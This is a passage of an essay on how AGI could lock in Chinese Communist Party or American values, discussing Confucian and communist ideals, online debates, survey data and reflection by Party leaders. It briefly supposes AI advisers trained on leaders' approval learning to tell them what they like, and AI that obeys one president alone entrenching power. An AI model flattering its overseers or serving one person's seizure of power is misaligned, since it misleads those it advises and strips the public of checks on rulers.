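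Bell applies both ideals to particular machines. A self-driving car gives a Confucian time to talk with relatives and a communist time to write or paint. A robot that looks after an old man is welcome if it leaves him more time for his family. But a Confucian would worry about him becoming attached to it, so the designers might make it ugly. An AI teacher is a second choice for Confucians, because a good teacher sets an example and shares meals and songs with students. Communists would accept one that helped students compose music, as long as it did not discourage the students' own creativity.

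This is an attractive picture, and more specific than anything in the Party's plans for 2049. Many people who are neither Confucian nor communist would enjoy a life with more time for family and creative work. But this is Bell's own view, and his examples concern the design of machines. He doesn't suggest how society would choose between the two ideals when they conflicted, as they might if a daughter wanted to spend her life painting and her parents wanted her at home. He also doesn't discuss what would happen to someone who wanted neither kind of life, or who came to think that both traditions had missed something important.

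The Confucian tradition of remonstrance, the duty of officials to tell a ruler that he is wrong, could help the Party leave room for reflection. The Ming official Hai Rui became famous for it in 1566, when he criticized the emperor and went to prison. In 1965 Mao's allies attacked a play about Hai Rui as a veiled criticism of Mao, which helped start the Cultural Revolution. Xi's government praises Hai Rui's honesty but punishes people who criticize Xi as directly as Hai Rui criticized the emperor.

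### Sharing the wealth, or free speech

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2025, one commenter expects China to share the gains from AGI more equally than America would. The commenter admits that China lacks free speech but considers fair distribution "at least 100x more important". Many people without work or savings might agree, since a free press is of limited use to someone who can't pay the rent. If a few companies owned the AI in America, most people could end up depending on whatever those companies and their political allies allowed them.

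Another commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* replies that Xi opposes generous benefits and, during downturns, has preferred to spend on industry and strategic technology. The commenter expects American politics to change quickly if AGI upset ordinary people's finances, because regular elections let voters change direction. On this view, America might adopt a basic income while still calling itself capitalist, much as China adopted markets while still calling itself socialist.

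Free speech also affects who gets what, so the choice is partly a false one. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. He contrasted India after independence with China between 1958 and 1961, when local officials reported false harvest figures and no newspaper could correct them. AI might give a future government accurate figures without journalists, but it would not by itself give the government a reason to act on them, as newspapers and elections do. If people's labour were no longer useful, they would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill or on some power of their own, and the Party offers them mainly goodwill.

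### Would an American-led order stay open?

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* doubts that an American victory would turn out much better. It notes that the United States has been the world's largest economy for decades and still shares its wealth very unequally, and it expects AI to help lock in an oligarchy. A commenter adds that particular officeholders, not "democracy", would control an American AGI, and that they too have reached the top partly because they like power.

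The usual reply is that American officeholders face courts, journalists and elections. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how rigid ideologies could damage the far future, a co-author defends this view, arguing that liberal democracies commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards, and often admit to them later, whereas a vanguard party removes the safeguards on principle. A Chinese-Indonesian sociologist objects that the United States supported the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Another reader observes that Marxists also excuse their failures by saying that leaders departed from their principles.

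The author makes the stronger case about institutions in this exchange, because people can learn from a system's secret files when it releases them. But that argument applies to institutions that depend on people. Judges have power because officials and soldiers carry out their rulings. If AI replaced those officials and soldiers and obeyed the president alone, elections would continue only as long as the president wanted them.

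MacAskill's paper for Forethought gives a gentler, American example of lock-in. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If America built AGI first and set AI to enforce those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future. Having AI enforce the constitution from the start could also have gone badly wrong. An AI faithful to the constitution of 1789 would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. It would have allowed amendments, but in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states, more than enough to block an amendment abolishing it. Americans abolished slavery through a civil war, which an AI ordered to keep the peace might have prevented.

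Liberal values alone would not make an American-led order safe. Americans can still organize against their rulers, and an unpopular leader normally has to leave office. Those advantages would survive AGI only if Americans kept control of the AI divided, for instance by having military systems refuse unlawful orders from any one person. The Party could also divide control within its leadership, but it has no principle that would let it share control with people outside the Party.

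### Are the public's values any kinder?

The case for giving more people a say assumes that their values would improve the result. A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some reason for caution. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three of these answers: that humanity should create a hell to punish evil people if none existed, that the evil should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

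On similar measures, one of the researchers later gave figures of about 16 to 19 per cent for China and 10 to 14 per cent for the United States. The Chinese figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers collected 2,980 responses and kept 1,084, excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or entered percentages that did not add up. Before the exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58 per cent of people deserved eternal pain. Afterwards, the top quarter of answers started at 10 per cent. Such a large drop suggests that many Chinese respondents were answering carelessly, and some of them may have passed the checks.

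The researchers reply that their main results changed little when they put the excluded people back. They also designed the measure so that random answers would seldom qualify, since "forever" was one of eleven options. But it was the last option, so someone who always ticked the final box could have qualified more easily.

Even if the figures are right, they cover the public in each country, not the Party's leaders, and they don't show what respondents would think after a serious discussion. They do suggest that a large minority in several countries might support terrible things if AI made them possible, so an open society would also need rights that a majority couldn't remove.

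### Reflection at the top

Suppose the Party kept all the power, but a few dozen leaders spent years discussing the Party's goals with very capable AI advisers. They could discuss forbidden subjects in private, because China's rules on AI content cover only services to the public. The advisers could give them accurate statistics, the best arguments for independent unions or religious freedom, and forecasts of how each would work out. The leaders might well find better policies, and they might come to rank their values differently.

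Party leaders have sometimes rejected accurate information, however. Mao purged Marshal Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap Forward, and an AI adviser would be easier to dismiss than a marshal with friends in the army. Forethought's paper argues that dictators never have to justify their moral views to anyone or hear an opposing one unless they choose to. And if engineers trained AI advisers on leaders' approval, the advisers would learn which conclusions leaders liked.

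The leaders would also lack the views of the people affected. They could argue with an AI imitation of a Uyghur farmer, but it would contain only what its makers had thought to include, and it could not refuse to cooperate or organize its neighbours. Real people often change a ruler's mind by making trouble, and many of the moral advances that effective altruists cite began with people the rulers had not consulted.

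The leaders' motives also matter. In a comment quoted on the page of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a defender of the essay suggests that people who only want to conquer are more open to reflection than ideological fanatics, who believe they already know what everyone deserves. If that is right, a cynical Party leadership might be less dangerous in the long run than a fanatical one. But MacAskill warns that the kind of person who wins absolute power is more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Such a person might be able to reflect but not want to.

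The hardest question for such a group would be whether the Party should keep ruling, because every member would lose out if the answer were no. At least one general secretary changed his mind about it. Zhao Ziyang, whom the Party removed in 1989, came to believe that parliamentary democracy was the best system yet found. He said so in memoirs he secretly recorded under house arrest, which were published in 2009 as *Prisoner of the State*. When he reached this conclusion he no longer had the power to act on it, and the Party kept him confined until he died in 2005.
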